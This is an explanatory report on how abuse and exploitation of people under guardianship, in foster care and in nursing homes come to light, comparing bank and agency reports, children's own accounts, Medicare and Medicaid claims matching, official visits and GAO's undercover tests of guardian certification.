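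But only people with investments have investment advisers, and many people under guardianship have few investments. The study also covers exploitation by anyone, and does not estimate the effect on exploitation by guardians. The safeguards might work less well against guardians. If a conservator controls the investment account, the adviser usually deals with the conservator, who may be able to choose the trusted contact. The laws allow an adviser who suspects the trusted contact not to call them, but the adviser then loses the more commonly used of the two powers.

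### Who calls adult protective services?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, anyone can report suspected abuse by a guardian to adult protective services, and most states require certain people to report suspected abuse of vulnerable adults. These duties make it hard to tell from a count of callers who first noticed the abuse. If a neighbour notices bruises and tells a visiting nurse who is required to report them, the records will list the nurse but may omit the neighbour.

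If the CFPB's sample is representative, 23% of the roughly 164,000 reports filed from April 2013 to September 2017 led to a call. That means financial companies made about 38,000 calls, or 8,400 a year, which is not many for the whole country. A New York study cited by the CFPB estimates that agencies that help victims hear of only 1 in 44 cases of financial abuse from any source.

State agencies voluntarily send data to the federal government through the National Adult Maltreatment Reporting System. These data have not settled how often guardians are the abusers, partly because a guardian can also be a relative. If a woman steals from her mother while serving as her guardian, an agency that classifies abusers by family relationship will record her only as a daughter.

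### When a correct alarm fails

If a bank correctly suspects a guardian of theft but only files a suspicious activity report, the one court that could remove the guardian probably won't hear about it. Similarly, the Social Security Administration interprets the Privacy Act as preventing it from telling state courts when a representative payee has misused benefits. Some conservators are also payees, so a judge could leave a person's savings with someone whom a federal agency has already caught misusing that person's benefits. In a 2014 survey cited by the National Center for State Courts, almost two-thirds of court respondents did not know what share of conservators were also payees.

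The guardian's legal authority also makes abuse harder for a bank to detect. In one case, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office alleged that a woman became her great-aunt's guardian and put about $229,000 into a joint guardianship account. More than $125,000 paid for the great-aunt's care, legal fees, taxes and similar costs. Prosecutors said the guardian also withdrew cash and wrote improper cheques. To the bank, much of this would have looked like a guardian doing her job, because she had the right to move the money into the account and spend it, and only the purpose of some payments was allegedly wrong.

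Banks can challenge someone with a power of attorney more easily than they can challenge a guardian. More than half the states have adopted a uniform law that lets a bank refuse to honour a power of attorney if it suspects abuse and reports it to adult protective services. A guardian's power comes from a court order, which a branch manager may be more reluctant to question. It would make sense for the bank to tell the court, since a judge can freeze the accounts while someone investigates, but a bank that has reported its suspicions to the Treasury may think it has done enough.

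If the bank calls adult protective services or the police, those agencies may leave the matter to the court that appointed the guardian. FinCEN also recommends that banks refer possible victims to a national fraud hotline, but this helps only if the victim can use a telephone privately and explain what happened. A guardian who controls the victim's calls could easily prevent that.

Courts sometimes respond to exploitation by appointing a new guardian. The Department of Justice lists asking a court for a guardian among the remedies for abuse of a power of attorney, and adult protective services can make the request too. *Relevant Statutes Bar Attempt to Compel Office of Adult Protective Services*, a commentary on a New Jersey appeal, describes an agency that asked for a lawyer and a temporary guardian for a vulnerable person and wanted the person's estate to pay both. A new guardianship may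 be the best option for someone whom a relative is robbing, but it takes away some of the person's rights, costs them money, and works only if the new guardian is honest.

### Barbara Lieberman

Barbara Lieberman was a prominent elder-law attorney in Atlantic County, New Jersey, who gave talks to older people about wills. She conspired with Jan Van Holt and Sondra Steen, sisters who ran a home-care company, to steal more than $2.7 million from 12 elderly clients between 2003 and 2012, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Owner of Senior Care Company Sentenced to 12 Years in State Prison* (2016). They chose clients who had substantial assets and usually no immediate family. Lieberman received a 10-year sentence in 2015.

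Lieberman was also a court-appointed guardian. *Betrayal of Trust*, a newspaper series (Mullen, 2015), reports that Lieberman was temporary guardian to Helen Hugo, a retired secretary, before a 2012 trial over whether Hugo could manage her own affairs. Hugo's niece and the niece's husband fought the guardianship and lost. Mullen writes that the court awarded the last of Hugo's retirement savings to the lawyers in the case, including Lieberman. A state agency then became Hugo's guardian. She had to live in a nursing home, without her cat, and could not write a cheque or receive her own post.

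A court gave temporary power over Hugo to Lieberman, a lawyer who was stealing from other old people at the time. The case does not show that Lieberman stole from Hugo, and Mullen writes that the thefts were in other cases. In one version of the story, Hugo's bank reported forged cheques and the report led to her guardianship, but this is unconfirmed. The Attorney General's announcements about Lieberman's crimes mention neither Hugo nor a bank report.

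The thefts depended on powers of attorney that the group forged or obtained under false pretences. Its members added their own names to victims' bank accounts or moved the money into accounts they controlled. They also kept paying some of the victims' bills, occasionally with another victim's money, so that nobody would notice. The thefts went on for about a decade. State officials do not credit a bank with discovering them, although a confidential bank report could have played a part.

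The investigation began when New Jersey's Office of the Public Guardian referred one victim's case to the State Police. A lawyer for Susan Hamlett, one of the company's aides, said Hamlett had started the investigation. Hamlett later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $100,000 from a client. Police arrested her and the two sisters in December 2012, but did not arrest Lieberman until March 2014.

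The official record reflects worse on adult protective services than on banks. Van Holt was a caseworker for the county's adult protective services from 2002 to 2007, and five of the 12 victims met her through that job. Another caseworker, William Price, admitted stealing $125,000 from a couple he met through his work there, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office. A bank clerk who called the county in 2006 about a wealthy, isolated customer might have reached either of them.

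## Foster care: official reports compared with what children say

Many of the adults around a foster child are professionals whom the law requires to report suspected abuse, so foster care should be where their presence is most likely to uncover it. They report a lot of abuse, but young people in care who answer questions in private describe much more than the professionals know about.

### What the official records count

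American states send the federal government one set of data on child abuse reports and another on children in foster care. Chapin Hall, a research centre in Chicago, notes on its project page *When Children are Not Safe in Out-of-Home Care* that most research on maltreatment in care was more than two decades old. In *Child maltreatment among children in out-of-home care*, Dworsky, Shpiegel and McCrae (2025) linked the two sets of data to produce newer figures. In a conference paper on the same study, Dworsky and colleagues say they used abuse reports from 2014 to 2020 and foster care records from 2014 to 2019. They kept only the 12 states that nearly always recorded where a child was living.

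In a given year, 6.5% of children in out-of-home care were the subject of a maltreatment report, and 0.9% were victims in a substantiated one. Agencies therefore confirmed maltreatment for about one in seven of the children reported. Maltreated children in care were more likely than other maltreated children to have experienced physical or sexual abuse, and less likely to have experienced neglect or emotional maltreatment. Children with disabilities faced a higher risk than other children in care.

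Social services made the largest share of the reports about children in care. For children living at home, schools and the police did.

Every state requires certain professionals, such as teachers, doctors and social workers, to report suspected child abuse, and most states also have reporting laws for vulnerable adults. Foster care and guardianship differ less in these laws than in how many of these professionals a person meets. A foster child has a caseworker, usually a school, and often a therapist, while an adult with dementia who lives with a guardian may see no such professional for months.

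Foster families also attract more suspicion than other families. In reviewing earlier research, *Child Maltreatment in Out of Home Care* (Tittle, Poertner and Garnier) cites the argument that communities watch foster homes closely, agencies hold them to stricter standards and worry about being sued, and foster parents know how to make a report. All of this should lead to more reports, including reports about minor things.

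It also matters who receives the report. Around 1980, a large agency in Minnesota began sending allegations about foster homes straight to child protection investigators instead of to the child's social worker or the staff who licensed foster homes. Over the next year and a half, investigators opened 125 cases in a county with 570 foster homes. Tittle and colleagues give no earlier figure for comparison, but under the new rule, the people who had approved a home no longer decided whether to take an accusation against it seriously.

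### Abuse from before the placement

Official counts of abuse in foster care include some abuse that happened outside it. Suppose a girl enters a foster home in March and tells her foster mother in June that her father assaulted her the year before. The foster mother calls the hotline, investigators confirm the abuse, and the state records a substantiated report about a child in care.

Tittle and colleagues measured how often maltreatment reported while a child was in care had happened before the child entered care. They studied Illinois, whose database recorded the date of the report but not the date of the abuse. They drew a random sample from the 691 substantiated reports about children in care in fiscal year 2000 and examined the investigation records for 292 of them. The maltreatment had happened before the child entered care in 80 cases (27%). About three-quarters of these incidents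 were sexual abuse, and the most common perpetrators were birth parents. A similar study of the previous year's reports had found that 16% involved maltreatment from before care.

If the 27% figure held for all 691 reports, about 190 of them concerned abuse that happened before the child entered care. More than 51,000 children spent time in these placements that year, so excluding those reports would lower the rate from about 1.4 reports per 100 children to 1.0.

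Foster parents, relatives acting as carers and institutional staff were the perpetrators in 64% of the other 212 cases, birth parents in 14% and other children in 8%. In 12 cases, the child was harmed or at risk during a visit with the birth parents that the agency appeared to have approved.

Dworsky and colleagues also had to use the date of the report in place of the date of the abuse, so the national study may overcount for the same reason. They selected children by where each child was living when the alleged maltreatment happened. This should have removed some older incidents, but only if the person filling in the form understood that the question was about that time.

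These late reports also suggest why counts might be too low. Investigators and caseworkers in Illinois had often noticed that children who had left home revealed past abuse there once they felt comfortable with a foster family, a caseworker or a therapist. If children reveal abuse in a foster home in the same way, people will hear of it only after the children have moved to another placement, gone back to their families or grown up, and it will be missing from the count for the year it happened.

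### Asking young people directly

*Using Multiple Informants to Assess Child Maltreatment* (Hambrick, Tunno and colleagues, 2014) compared the case files of 97 young people in foster care in a Midwestern state with their own accounts. They were 8 to 22 years old, with an average age of 13 and a half. A former employee of the state agency, who had never worked with any of them, read each file and noted which types of abuse had been alleged, whether or not the allegations were substantiated. The young people answered questions about the same types on a computer.

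| Type of maltreatment | In the case file | In the young person's account | Young people with nothing on file who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 71% | 95% | 29 of 30 |
| Sexual abuse | 41% | 49% | 31 of 59 |
| Neglect | 85% | 90% | 15 of 17 |
| Psychological abuse | 51% | 99% | Nearly all |

The questions covered the young person's whole life and, for physical abuse, anyone who had hurt them. Most of the abuse may have happened before they entered care, so the table can't show how common maltreatment in care is. One "yes" was also enough to be counted, and few teenagers anywhere could answer "no" to all the questions on psychological abuse, which included whether anyone had ever blamed them for their own problems.

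The figures for sexual abuse are harder to dismiss. The files and the interviews give similar totals but identify largely different people, so anyone relying on only one source would have missed many of the young people identified by the other. Of the 38 young people with sexual abuse on file, 20 did not report any in the interview. Hardly any of these 20 were under 13, so Hambrick and colleagues suspect that the older ones were reluctant to disclose it even to a computer.

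An earlier study by Everson and colleagues found wider gaps. Esposito summarizes it in *Concordance between adolescents' self-reports and agency determinations of childhood maltreatment*. The participants were adolescents whom researchers had identified before age two as at higher risk of maltreatment. Agency records showed physical abuse for 5% of them, but 21% reported it themselves. For sexual abuse the figures were 2% and 9%, and for psychological abuse 6% and 39%.

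### What Dutch professionals missed

A Dutch study, *The Prevalence of Child Sexual Abuse in Out-of-Home Care* (Euser, Alink and colleagues, 2013), comes closer to measuring how much abuse in care professionals fail to notice. It was part of the research for the Samson committee, a government inquiry into the sexual abuse of children whom the Dutch state had placed in care. The researchers asked professionals and adolescents about the same year, 2010, and counted only abuse that happened while the child was in care. They defined sexual abuse as any sexual interaction that was against the child's will or that the child had no chance to refuse. It could involve adults or other children and did not have to include physical contact.

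The 264 professionals worked directly with children in foster care, residential homes and juvenile detention. They described every case they suspected among the 6,281 children they had worked with, including cases that nobody had reported. They knew of 21 victims, which the researchers converted to a rate of 3.5 per 1,000 children. The 329 adolescents, who had been 12 to 17 years old in 2010, answered questions on a researcher's laptop. Of these, 78 reported sexual abuse, a rate of 248 per 1,000. (The article's abstract gives 58 per 1,000, which is actually the figure for Dutch adolescents in general.)

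The adolescents' rate is 71 times the professionals' rate, partly because the professionals were describing children of all ages, while the adolescents were answering 24 detailed questions about sexual abuse. For children aged 12 and over, the professionals' rate was about 5 per 1,000. When Euser and colleagues counted only the four questions that an earlier national survey had used, the adolescents' rate fell to 143 per 1,000, about 29 times the professionals' rate for that age group.

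The difference remains large when only penetration is counted. Twenty-seven adolescents, or 86 per 1,000, reported it, while the professionals knew of eight cases. Roughly 3,600 of the children they worked with were 12 or older, so even if all eight victims were in that age group, the rate would be about 2 per 1,000.

Only about half of the 669 adolescents the researchers invited took part, and those with abuse to report may have been more willing. But even if none of the others had experienced any abuse, the 78 who reported it would amount to 117 per 1,000, more than 20 times the professionals' rate.

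Dutch researchers had used the same method to study children in general. Professionals reported 0.7 victims per 1,000 children aged 12 and over, while adolescents reported 58 per 1,000, about 83 times as many. So professionals who work in care seem to notice a larger share of sexual abuse than those who work with the general population. The professionals' rates come from a handful of cases, and the victims they knew about may not be the ones who would tell a researcher. Still, this is some evidence that having more professionals around a child helps them detect sexual abuse, though not nearly enough of it.

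The professionals also seem to have misjudged where the risk was. They reported sexual abuse of children aged 12 and over at about the same rate in foster and residential care, but adolescents reported much more of it in residential care (280 per 1,000, compared with 168 in foster care). On the four standard questions, adolescents in foster care reported no more sexual abuse than similar adolescents in the general Dutch population.

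These rates include abuse by people other than carers. Among the adolescents in residential care who described the perpetrator, 57% named another adolescent in the same facility and 13% named an employee. In foster care, 27% named a foster parent or another adult in the family. A caseworker who asks a child only about the foster parents could miss most of the abuse the Dutch adolescents described.

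### How long people take to tell anyone

Many people abused in care say nothing until long after they have left. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, a national inquiry that ran from 2013 to 2017, invited survivors to speak to a commissioner in private. According to its *Final information update* (2019), these sessions covered 7,981 survivors, whose average age at the time was 52. About 41% described abuse in out-of-home care, most of it before 1990.

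The Royal Commission's *Identifying and disclosing child sexual abuse* reports that survivors took an average of 23.9 years to tell anyone, 20.6 for women and 25.6 for men. These figures come from 4,817 sessions and include people abused in schools and churches as well as in care. The abuse typically began when the child was about 10, so a former foster child with an average delay would first tell someone in their mid-thirties, well over a decade after they last had a caseworker.

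The Royal Commission's *Private sessions* reports that about one in ten survivors had told nobody before they told the Commission. *Child sexual abuse in religiously affiliated and secular institutions*, a study of a German government programme for survivors, also describes many participants who had never revealed the abuse before.

The Australian average could be wrong in either direction, because the survivors were volunteers. People who spoke up at once and got help had less reason to attend, and people who still haven't told anyone are missing. The sessions are therefore a poor guide to recent trends. Only 3.7% of survivors described abuse in out-of-home care since 1990, but that figure could not include someone abused in 2010 who will first mention it in 2035.

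Most survivors who were under 25 at their session had told a parent first, often soon after the abuse. More than a third of this group described abuse in out-of-home care since 1990. The high rate of telling parents is encouraging, but it partly reflects how the Commission heard about these cases. Fewer than half of the young people attended in person, and in many cases a parent or carer told the story for them, which could not have happened if the child had told nobody.

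Older survivors who had told someone as children before 1990 mostly described bad reactions. Parents and institution staff often disbelieved, ignored or punished them. Of the survivors who discussed what had stopped them from telling, 29% said there had been no one to tell. Sometimes the abuser also handled complaints. Of those who waited until adulthood to tell, 46% gave shame as the reason.

The Royal Commission's *Contemporary out-of-home care* concluded that Australia still had no reliable estimate of how many children experience sexual abuse in care. According to AIHW's *Improving national data on safety in care*, the Commission wanted governments to record, for each substantiated report, when the abuse happened, who committed it and in what type of placement. Illinois could have avoided much of its confusion by recording when the abuse happened.

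### What a private interview changes

A caseworker who visits a foster home every month may still learn less about abuse than an unfamiliar researcher who questions the child by computer. Hambrick and colleagues' participants heard the questions through headphones, so nobody nearby could tell what they were being asked. The questions also described specific acts, such as a kick or a punch, so a child could report abuse without raising the subject or knowing that it counted as abuse. This matters because 8% of the Australian survivors who discussed barriers had not known at the time that they were being abused.

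Answering also had different consequences. The researchers did not pass on accounts of past abuse, because they feared that children would otherwise stay silent to protect their original families. They did act on signs of current harm. About three of the 97 young people described ongoing abuse, which the researchers reported to child protection. All three were in state custody at the time, but three cases are too few to compare with the official rate of 0.9% a year.

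A caseworker can't promise that kind of confidentiality, but can at least see the child alone. The Royal Commission recommended regular visits that give children a chance to talk without their carers present and let the visitor watch how the carers treat them. Talking to a child in the kitchen with the foster mother there might satisfy a rule about monthly visits, but a frightened child is unlikely to say much in front of her.

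Some children also withhold details when their answers are confidential. Of the Dutch adolescents who reported sexual abuse on a confidential questionnaire, 46% would not say how they knew the perpetrator.

These surveys omit the children who are least able to complain, including those who cannot answer questions. Hambrick and colleagues included nobody under 8 and excluded young people with a diagnosis of intellectual disability or autism. The Dutch survey started at age 12 and left out adolescents with intellectual disabilities because the questionnaire would have been too hard for them. These limits are reasonable, because a two-year-old can't follow a question about last year, and a researcher who simplifies it too much may suggest the answer.

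Some of the omitted children seem to be at particular risk. Euser, Alink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of child sexual abuse in out-of-home care*, asked 104 professionals about children in care with a mild intellectual disability. The professionals' answers gave a rate of 9.8 victims per 1,000, nearly three times the rate for other children in care. The true rate is very high if professionals miss as much abuse among these children as they do among other adolescents, but there is no survey of these children to check this against.

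Survivors with disabilities also seem to have been less likely to reach the Royal Commission. They made up about 4% of survivors in its private sessions, but an expert witness estimated that 24% to 30% of Australian children in care have a disability. The two figures cover different periods and institutions, so the comparison is rough.

There is almost no evidence about infants. Dworsky and colleagues found that children under two made up a smaller share of maltreatment victims in care than of all children in care. This could mean that babies are safer in foster care than older children are, or that adults miss more of the maltreatment because babies can't tell a therapist about it and most don't go to school.

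### How far to trust children and allegations

Many foster carers would object to putting so much weight on what children say. *Maltreatment and Allegations of Maltreatment in Foster Care* (Biehal and Parry, 2010), a British review, describes the damage an unfounded allegation can do. In surveys of accused carers, agencies had removed the child in a third to a half of cases, so a child can lose a settled home because of a false or mistaken report. Some carers waited more than three months for a result, and in one survey more than half said the investigation had made them want to give up fostering.

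Unfounded allegations are also common. In a 1990s survey of English agencies, investigators had examined allegations against 4% of foster homes in a year. They judged half of the allegations unfounded and 22% true, and could not decide about 20%. The rest were still under investigation. A survey of carers around the same time found that only 6% of allegations had led to a finding of maltreatment. But that survey covered only people who were still fostering, so it probably missed carers whom investigators had found guilty.

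An allegation that investigators can't confirm may still be true, especially when the only witnesses are a child and the accused adult. Hambrick and colleagues cite research showing that children with unsubstantiated reports resemble children with substantiated ones in their behaviour and risk of later maltreatment. They also cite evidence that whether an agency confirms a report often depends on the caseworker and local procedure.

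Dworsky and colleagues found that agencies were less likely to confirm reports about children in care than reports about other children, whatever the type of maltreatment and whoever made the report. Nervous professionals may report every bruise on a foster child, or agencies may be reluctant to find fault with homes they chose. The data are consistent with either explanation or both.

Children's answers to surveys can be wrong. Euser and colleagues excluded 12 adolescents who had answered in an obvious pattern or claimed something very unlikely, such as more than 100 perpetrators. Others may have misunderstood a question. But the professionals' rate of 5 per 1,000 could be correct only if almost all the adolescents' reports of abuse were wrong. About 45 of the Dutch adolescents reported sexual abuse on the four standard questions, and at the professionals' rate only one or two of them would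 have experienced it.

Young people also leave out some of the abuse recorded in their files. In Hambrick and colleagues' study, they confirmed nearly all the physical abuse and neglect but omitted more than half of the sexual abuse. If that is typical, surveys of adolescents probably miss a good deal of sexual abuse, as well as including some that did not happen. Cooley, Jackson and Stoolmiller note in *Discrepancies in youth self-report and case file report of maltreatment and association* that researchers have no gold standard for identifying victims, so they cannot simply use one source to judge the accuracy of the other.

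An allegation is therefore a poor basis for punishing a carer without an investigation. But agencies should not discount what children say, because hardly anyone else knows about some kinds of abuse.

### Relatives, teachers, caseworkers and courts

Caseworkers and their colleagues in social services make the most reports in foster care, but, as with calls to adult protective services, the caller may not have been the first to know. In the Illinois cases from before the placement, foster parents, institutional staff, caseworkers and therapists made the calls, often passing on what a child had told them. Crediting only the caller overlooks the child's part in the discovery and how much depends on the child having someone to trust, which is hard to arrange when placements and caseworkers keep changing.

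A child's disclosure can also go no further than the caseworker. The Royal Commission heard from 257 survivors of sexual abuse in Australian care since 1990. It learned of caseworkers who responded to a child in ways that were grossly inadequate or put the child at further risk, even though most care providers had written procedures for handling allegations. A law that requires caseworkers to report abuse doesn't help much if the caseworker doesn't believe the child.

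In the American figures, teachers make a smaller share of the reports about foster children than of those about children at home. That could be because caseworkers notice the abuse first, or because foster children change schools, and a teacher who has known a child for six weeks has little chance of noticing that the child's behaviour has changed.

The state has taken the child away from some relatives and may have placed the child with others. Parents told the Royal Commission that they had warned care providers and government departments about abuse and that nobody had acted. An agency has some reason to doubt a mother whose child it removed, but she may be the first person the child tells.

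Relatives who act as foster carers may be less willing to report other family members. In Illinois, about 19% of substantiated reports about children living with relatives concerned abuse from before the child entered care, compared with about a third in other placements. Tittle and colleagues suggest that relatives may see little point in reporting old abuse or may still be in touch with the abuser, and that children may be less open with them. When abuse happened during a placement with relatives, the perpetrator was a birth parent in 23% of cases, about twice the share in unrelated foster homes.

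None of these studies counts the abuse that came to light because of a court review or hearing, although a court or review panel should look at each American foster child's case at least every six months. A judge mostly hears what the caseworker, the child's lawyer or a volunteer has already learned. If a child confides in the lawyer the day before a hearing and the lawyer calls the hotline, the state will record a report from a lawyer, even though the child might have said nothing without the hearing.

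## Checks that do not wait for a complaint: matched records, visits and undercover tests

Even when a person has no relatives and cannot speak, other people may record evidence of harm to her. If she breaks her hip, the hospital's bill to her insurer records the treatment. An official who visits can see how she lives. Neither check depends on a complaint, and both can reveal physical harm, which an audit of accounts usually misses. Investigators can also submit an invented case and see whether anyone stops it.

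### Hospital bills without incident reports

In Connecticut, a group home must tell the state when a resident with a developmental disability suffers a severe injury. The hospital that treats the resident bills Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and the home can't edit that bill. If Medicaid has a bill for a broken leg but the state has no incident report, the home probably failed to report the injury.

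The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made this comparison in several states. HHS OIG's *Connecticut Did Not Comply With Federal and State Requirements for Critical Incidents* covers January 2012 to June 2014. The auditors worked as follows:

1. They extracted 2,963 emergency room claims for group home residents.
2. They kept 310 visits by 245 residents aged 18 to 59. In each visit, the hospital had recorded at least one of 40 diagnoses that resembled the causes of death in an earlier state report on suspicious deaths.
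3. They asked the state's Department of Developmental Services which visits met its own definition of a critical incident. It identified 176.
4. They checked whether the home had reported each of the 176.

The homes had not reported 24 of them (14%). The department did worse with the other 152, referring only one to the agency that investigated abuse, although its own officials had classed them all as severe injuries. The department objected that an emergency visit for a known chronic condition is no reason to suspect abuse, which is reasonable in general but does not justify failing to refer severe injuries.

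HHS OIG's *Group Homes*, an overview of these audits, puts the share of incidents not reported to the appropriate police or state agencies at "up to 99 percent". That figure refers to what the state of Connecticut failed to pass on. The homes there had themselves reported 86% of the incidents.

HHS OIG's *Pennsylvania Did Not Fully Comply With Federal and State Requirements* (2020) describes a similar comparison for 2015 and 2016 that also included hospital stays. Pennsylvania care companies had failed to report two deaths and thousands of other incidents, according to Transforming Health's *Deaths of people with intellectual disabilities in Pa. went unreported* (2020). The audits don't depend on complaints about particular residents, but news stories and a request from Congress prompted the series.

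### Forty incidents that nobody reported

Nursing homes must tell state inspectors about suspected abuse or neglect, and about suspicious injuries that nobody can explain. HHS OIG's *Incidents of Potential Abuse and Neglect at Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2019) checked whether they do, using claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Auditors searched for people who went straight from a nursing home to an emergency room in 2016 with any of 580 diagnoses, such as head injuries, broken thigh bones and poisonings. They left out diagnoses that explicitly name abuse.

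This produced 37,607 claims. The auditors randomly sampled 256 from eight states, obtained the hospital and nursing home records, and reviewed them with the state inspectors. The inspectors decided the homes should have reported 51 of the incidents: 24 of possible neglect, 24 unexplained injuries and 3 of possible abuse.

The homes had reported only 8 of the 51. Third parties had reported 3 of the remaining 43, so nobody had told the inspectors about the other 40. From the sample, HHS OIG estimated that 7,831 of the year's claims involved potential abuse or neglect, and that homes had failed to report 6,608 of those.

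This is unusually direct evidence about third-party reporting, because the auditors identified the incidents without relying on reports. When a home did not report an incident, someone else told the inspectors in 7% of cases. Relatives may have complained more often, but to people other than the inspectors. In one case in the sample, a man's wife told emergency room staff that the nursing home had not looked after his feeding tube properly.

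In another case, a nursing home gave a 65-year-old resident an opioid every four hours when the doctor had ordered it every six. A visiting relative might have noticed only that the resident was sleepy. The resident arrived at the hospital in critical condition, with failing lungs and kidneys, and recovered after receiving an antidote. According to the home's records, the cause was a copying error. The home retrained the nurse but did not tell the state.

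Most of the homes that replied to the auditors believed they had no duty to report, so not every failure to report was concealment. Inspectors in different states also disagreed about what makes an injury "suspicious". Deciding whether a fall amounts to potential neglect takes more judgement than establishing whether a hospital treated someone for a severe injury, which is largely a question of fact. This difference may help to explain why nursing homes failed to report 84% of incidents and Connecticut's group homes only 14%.

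The method also raises many false alarms. The inspectors found no potential abuse or neglect in 205 of the 256 files, or four out of five. Nearly half of the other 51 involved unexplained injuries, some of which may have had innocent causes. A false alarm mostly takes up a reviewer's time, because nobody accuses a carer before reading the file.

### When the doctor had already written "abuse"

False alarms almost disappear if the search is limited to diagnoses that name abuse or neglect, such as "adult sexual abuse, suspected". HHS OIG's *CMS Could Use Medicare Data To Identify Instances of Potential Abuse* (2019) searched Medicare claims for 17 such diagnoses, wherever the patient lived. HHS OIG's *CMS Can Do More To Leverage Medicare Claims Data* repeated the search with later claims.

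| | Injuries that might be abuse, nursing homes | Diagnoses naming abuse or neglect | The same, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016 | January 2015 to June 2017 | 2019 and 2020 |
| Claims found | 37,607 | 34,664 | 30,258 |
| Files read | 256 | 100 | 100 |
| Files with evidence of potential abuse or neglect | 51 | 94 | 93 |
| Estimated claims where nobody made the required or expected report | 6,608 (by the home to state inspectors) | 9,294 (to police) | 7,298 (to police) |

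The searches for named abuse are accurate because a doctor or nurse had already recognised the problem. They mainly show that a suspicion was recorded on the hospital's bill and not passed on, though some of the hospitals may have called adult protective services instead of the police.

These searches also reach people outside institutions. Most of the incidents happened outside medical facilities, and health workers were the alleged perpetrators in an estimated 2,574 of the 2015 to 2017 claims. Some of the others may have been guardians, but the estimates don't count them separately. Courts could learn more if someone matched lists of people under guardianship with hospital claims, but courts in Minnesota and elsewhere would first need reliable lists.

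All these searches miss anyone who never gets to a hospital. The man whom the Missouri taxi driver kept in his basement would not have appeared in any claim unless the driver called a doctor. Claims are also a poor way to detect theft, humiliation and loneliness.

### Getting agencies to use the method

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, could search its claims for signs of abuse every month. In 2019 it rejected three of the HHS inspector general's four recommendations on using the data, because hospitals have up to a year to submit a claim and the information might come too late. But hospitals had submitted the nursing home claims after 23 days on average, and more than 80% within 30 days. That is too slow to help someone in immediate danger, but much faster than an annual accounting. The agency accepted four new recommendations after the repeat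 audit, but in February 2026 the inspector general still listed three of them as unimplemented.

Some states have gone further and set up monthly record matches. Iowa compares the main diagnosis on emergency room claims with its incident reports, and told HHS OIG that it would add secondary diagnoses. Connecticut's Department of Developmental Services gained access to the state's Medicaid claims in April 2020 and built a match using 45,871 diagnosis codes.

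HHS OIG's *Connecticut Implemented Our Prior Audit Recommendations* (2023) reports that the number of unreported critical incidents fell from 24 in the first audit to 3 in 2020. The auditors call this a significant improvement, but the state had also narrowed its definition of a severe injury from any injury that needed emergency room treatment to one that involved a hospital admission. Only 6 of the original 176 incidents would have met the new definition. The first audit also covered two and a half years, compared with one year for the second, so the fall is weak evidence that homes had become more honest.

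The follow-up also found that the homes had failed to report 163 (9%) of 1,813 incidents of potential abuse or neglect in 2020. The state's new match would have missed most of these because it covered only hospital admissions. Officials later added sexual assaults treated in emergency rooms, but had not started adding other injuries treated there.

Foster care has a more basic problem, because many states don't keep the records that a match would need. HHS OIG surveyed every state child welfare agency for *Many States Lack Information To Monitor Maltreatment in Residential Facilities for Children* (2024) and found that many had missing or incomplete information about the group homes and institutions where they place children. ABC News' *States fail to track abuses in foster care facilities* reports that more than a dozen states don't track repeated abuse at one facility, or across facilities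 with the same owner. Nearly 50,000 children live in such facilities. A company could therefore have one substantiated report at each of ten homes without any official noticing a pattern. Reporters found patterns like this in guardianship files by reading many cases together, and a state with a proper database could find them much faster.

### Seeing the person

A visitor can notice things that no form records. In GAO's California case, a county guardian who stole from her clients claimed $225 for jewellery she said she had bought for an elderly woman, including three pairs of earrings for pierced ears. An auditor with the receipts might have approved the expense, but the woman didn't have pierced ears, and investigators later found the earrings in the guardian's home. The guardian also placed several clients in facilities that her friends owned, almost an hour away, and an investigator described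 one facility as "a complete hellhole".

Unlike the other methods, visits can also raise the question of whether the person needs a guardian at all. Matching records can't reveal that a guardianship is unnecessary, because it produces no hospital bill and its accounts may be perfect. In *Stripped of Funds, Stripped of Rights*, Diller and Salzman (2021) argue from their work as lawyers for older people that courts often impose guardianship where something less restrictive would do.

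Several kinds of official already make visits. *Incapacitated Adults* (Brown, 2011), GAO testimony to the Senate, describes court investigators in some states who see people under guardianship regularly or when a need arises. The Department of Veterans Affairs visits veterans who cannot manage their benefits, to reassess their condition and check how the person managing the money is spending it. The Social Security Administration must periodically review certain organisations that act as representative payees, and individuals who do so for 15 or more people.

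A 2018 federal law made each state's protection and advocacy organisation, an independent body with legal powers to investigate abuse of people with disabilities, responsible for reviewing payees. Its reviewers interview beneficiaries as well as checking the payee's records. The law made the reviews more independent, but the periodic reviews still do not cover a daughter who receives only her mother's benefits. That is a serious gap if payees resemble Minnesota's conservators, because most of the confirmed exploiters there were relatives.

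Large payees can also get past reviewers. Periodic reviews are meant to check organisations like Ayudando Guardians, the New Mexico firm, but its own employees exposed it. That happened before the new reviewers took over, so the case is evidence only about the old system.

The evidence that visits work, including the Associated Press's reporting from California, comes from individual cases, not counts. In the Alaska case, after the visitor exposed that a company had overcharged a veteran, the court moved the veteran to a new company founded by former employees of the first. When concerns arose about that company too, the court turned to a state office, which sued both companies. The veteran's lawyer eventually recovered $42,500 from the first company, less than half of the veteran's inheritance.

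What a visitor can find depends partly on whether the guardian knows the visitor is coming. With a week's notice, a guardian can wash the sheets and coach the person on what to say, but can't heal a bedsore or make a starving man gain weight. State inspectors can investigate nursing homes unannounced, but an investigation that depends on a report won't happen for incidents like the 40 that nobody reported. A surprise visit to a private house is harder to arrange, and a daughter who is an honest guardian may resent it. It also matters whether the visitor sees the person alone, as it does with foster children.

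### Two applicants who did not exist

Some states certify professional guardians. In 2010, GAO tested whether courts could rely on certification to screen out unfit applicants by inventing two applicants of its own. One had $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a credit score of 528. The other used a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the certification requirements in all four states GAO tried: Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina.

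For Illinois and Nevada, the investigators passed a national exam run by the Center for Guardianship Certification. One claimed a law degree, and the other claimed three years at a guardianship firm that did not exist. The Center checked neither claim, and the exam's proctor accepted their fake driving licences. In New York they took a seven-hour course with no test, and the court system then listed them on its website as eligible for appointment. North Carolina's guardianship association sent them identification badges two weeks after they passed its exam.

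New York law bars people with felony convictions from serving as guardians, but officials told GAO that the courts relied on guardians to disclose their own convictions. Someone willing to steal from a person with dementia may not disclose one.

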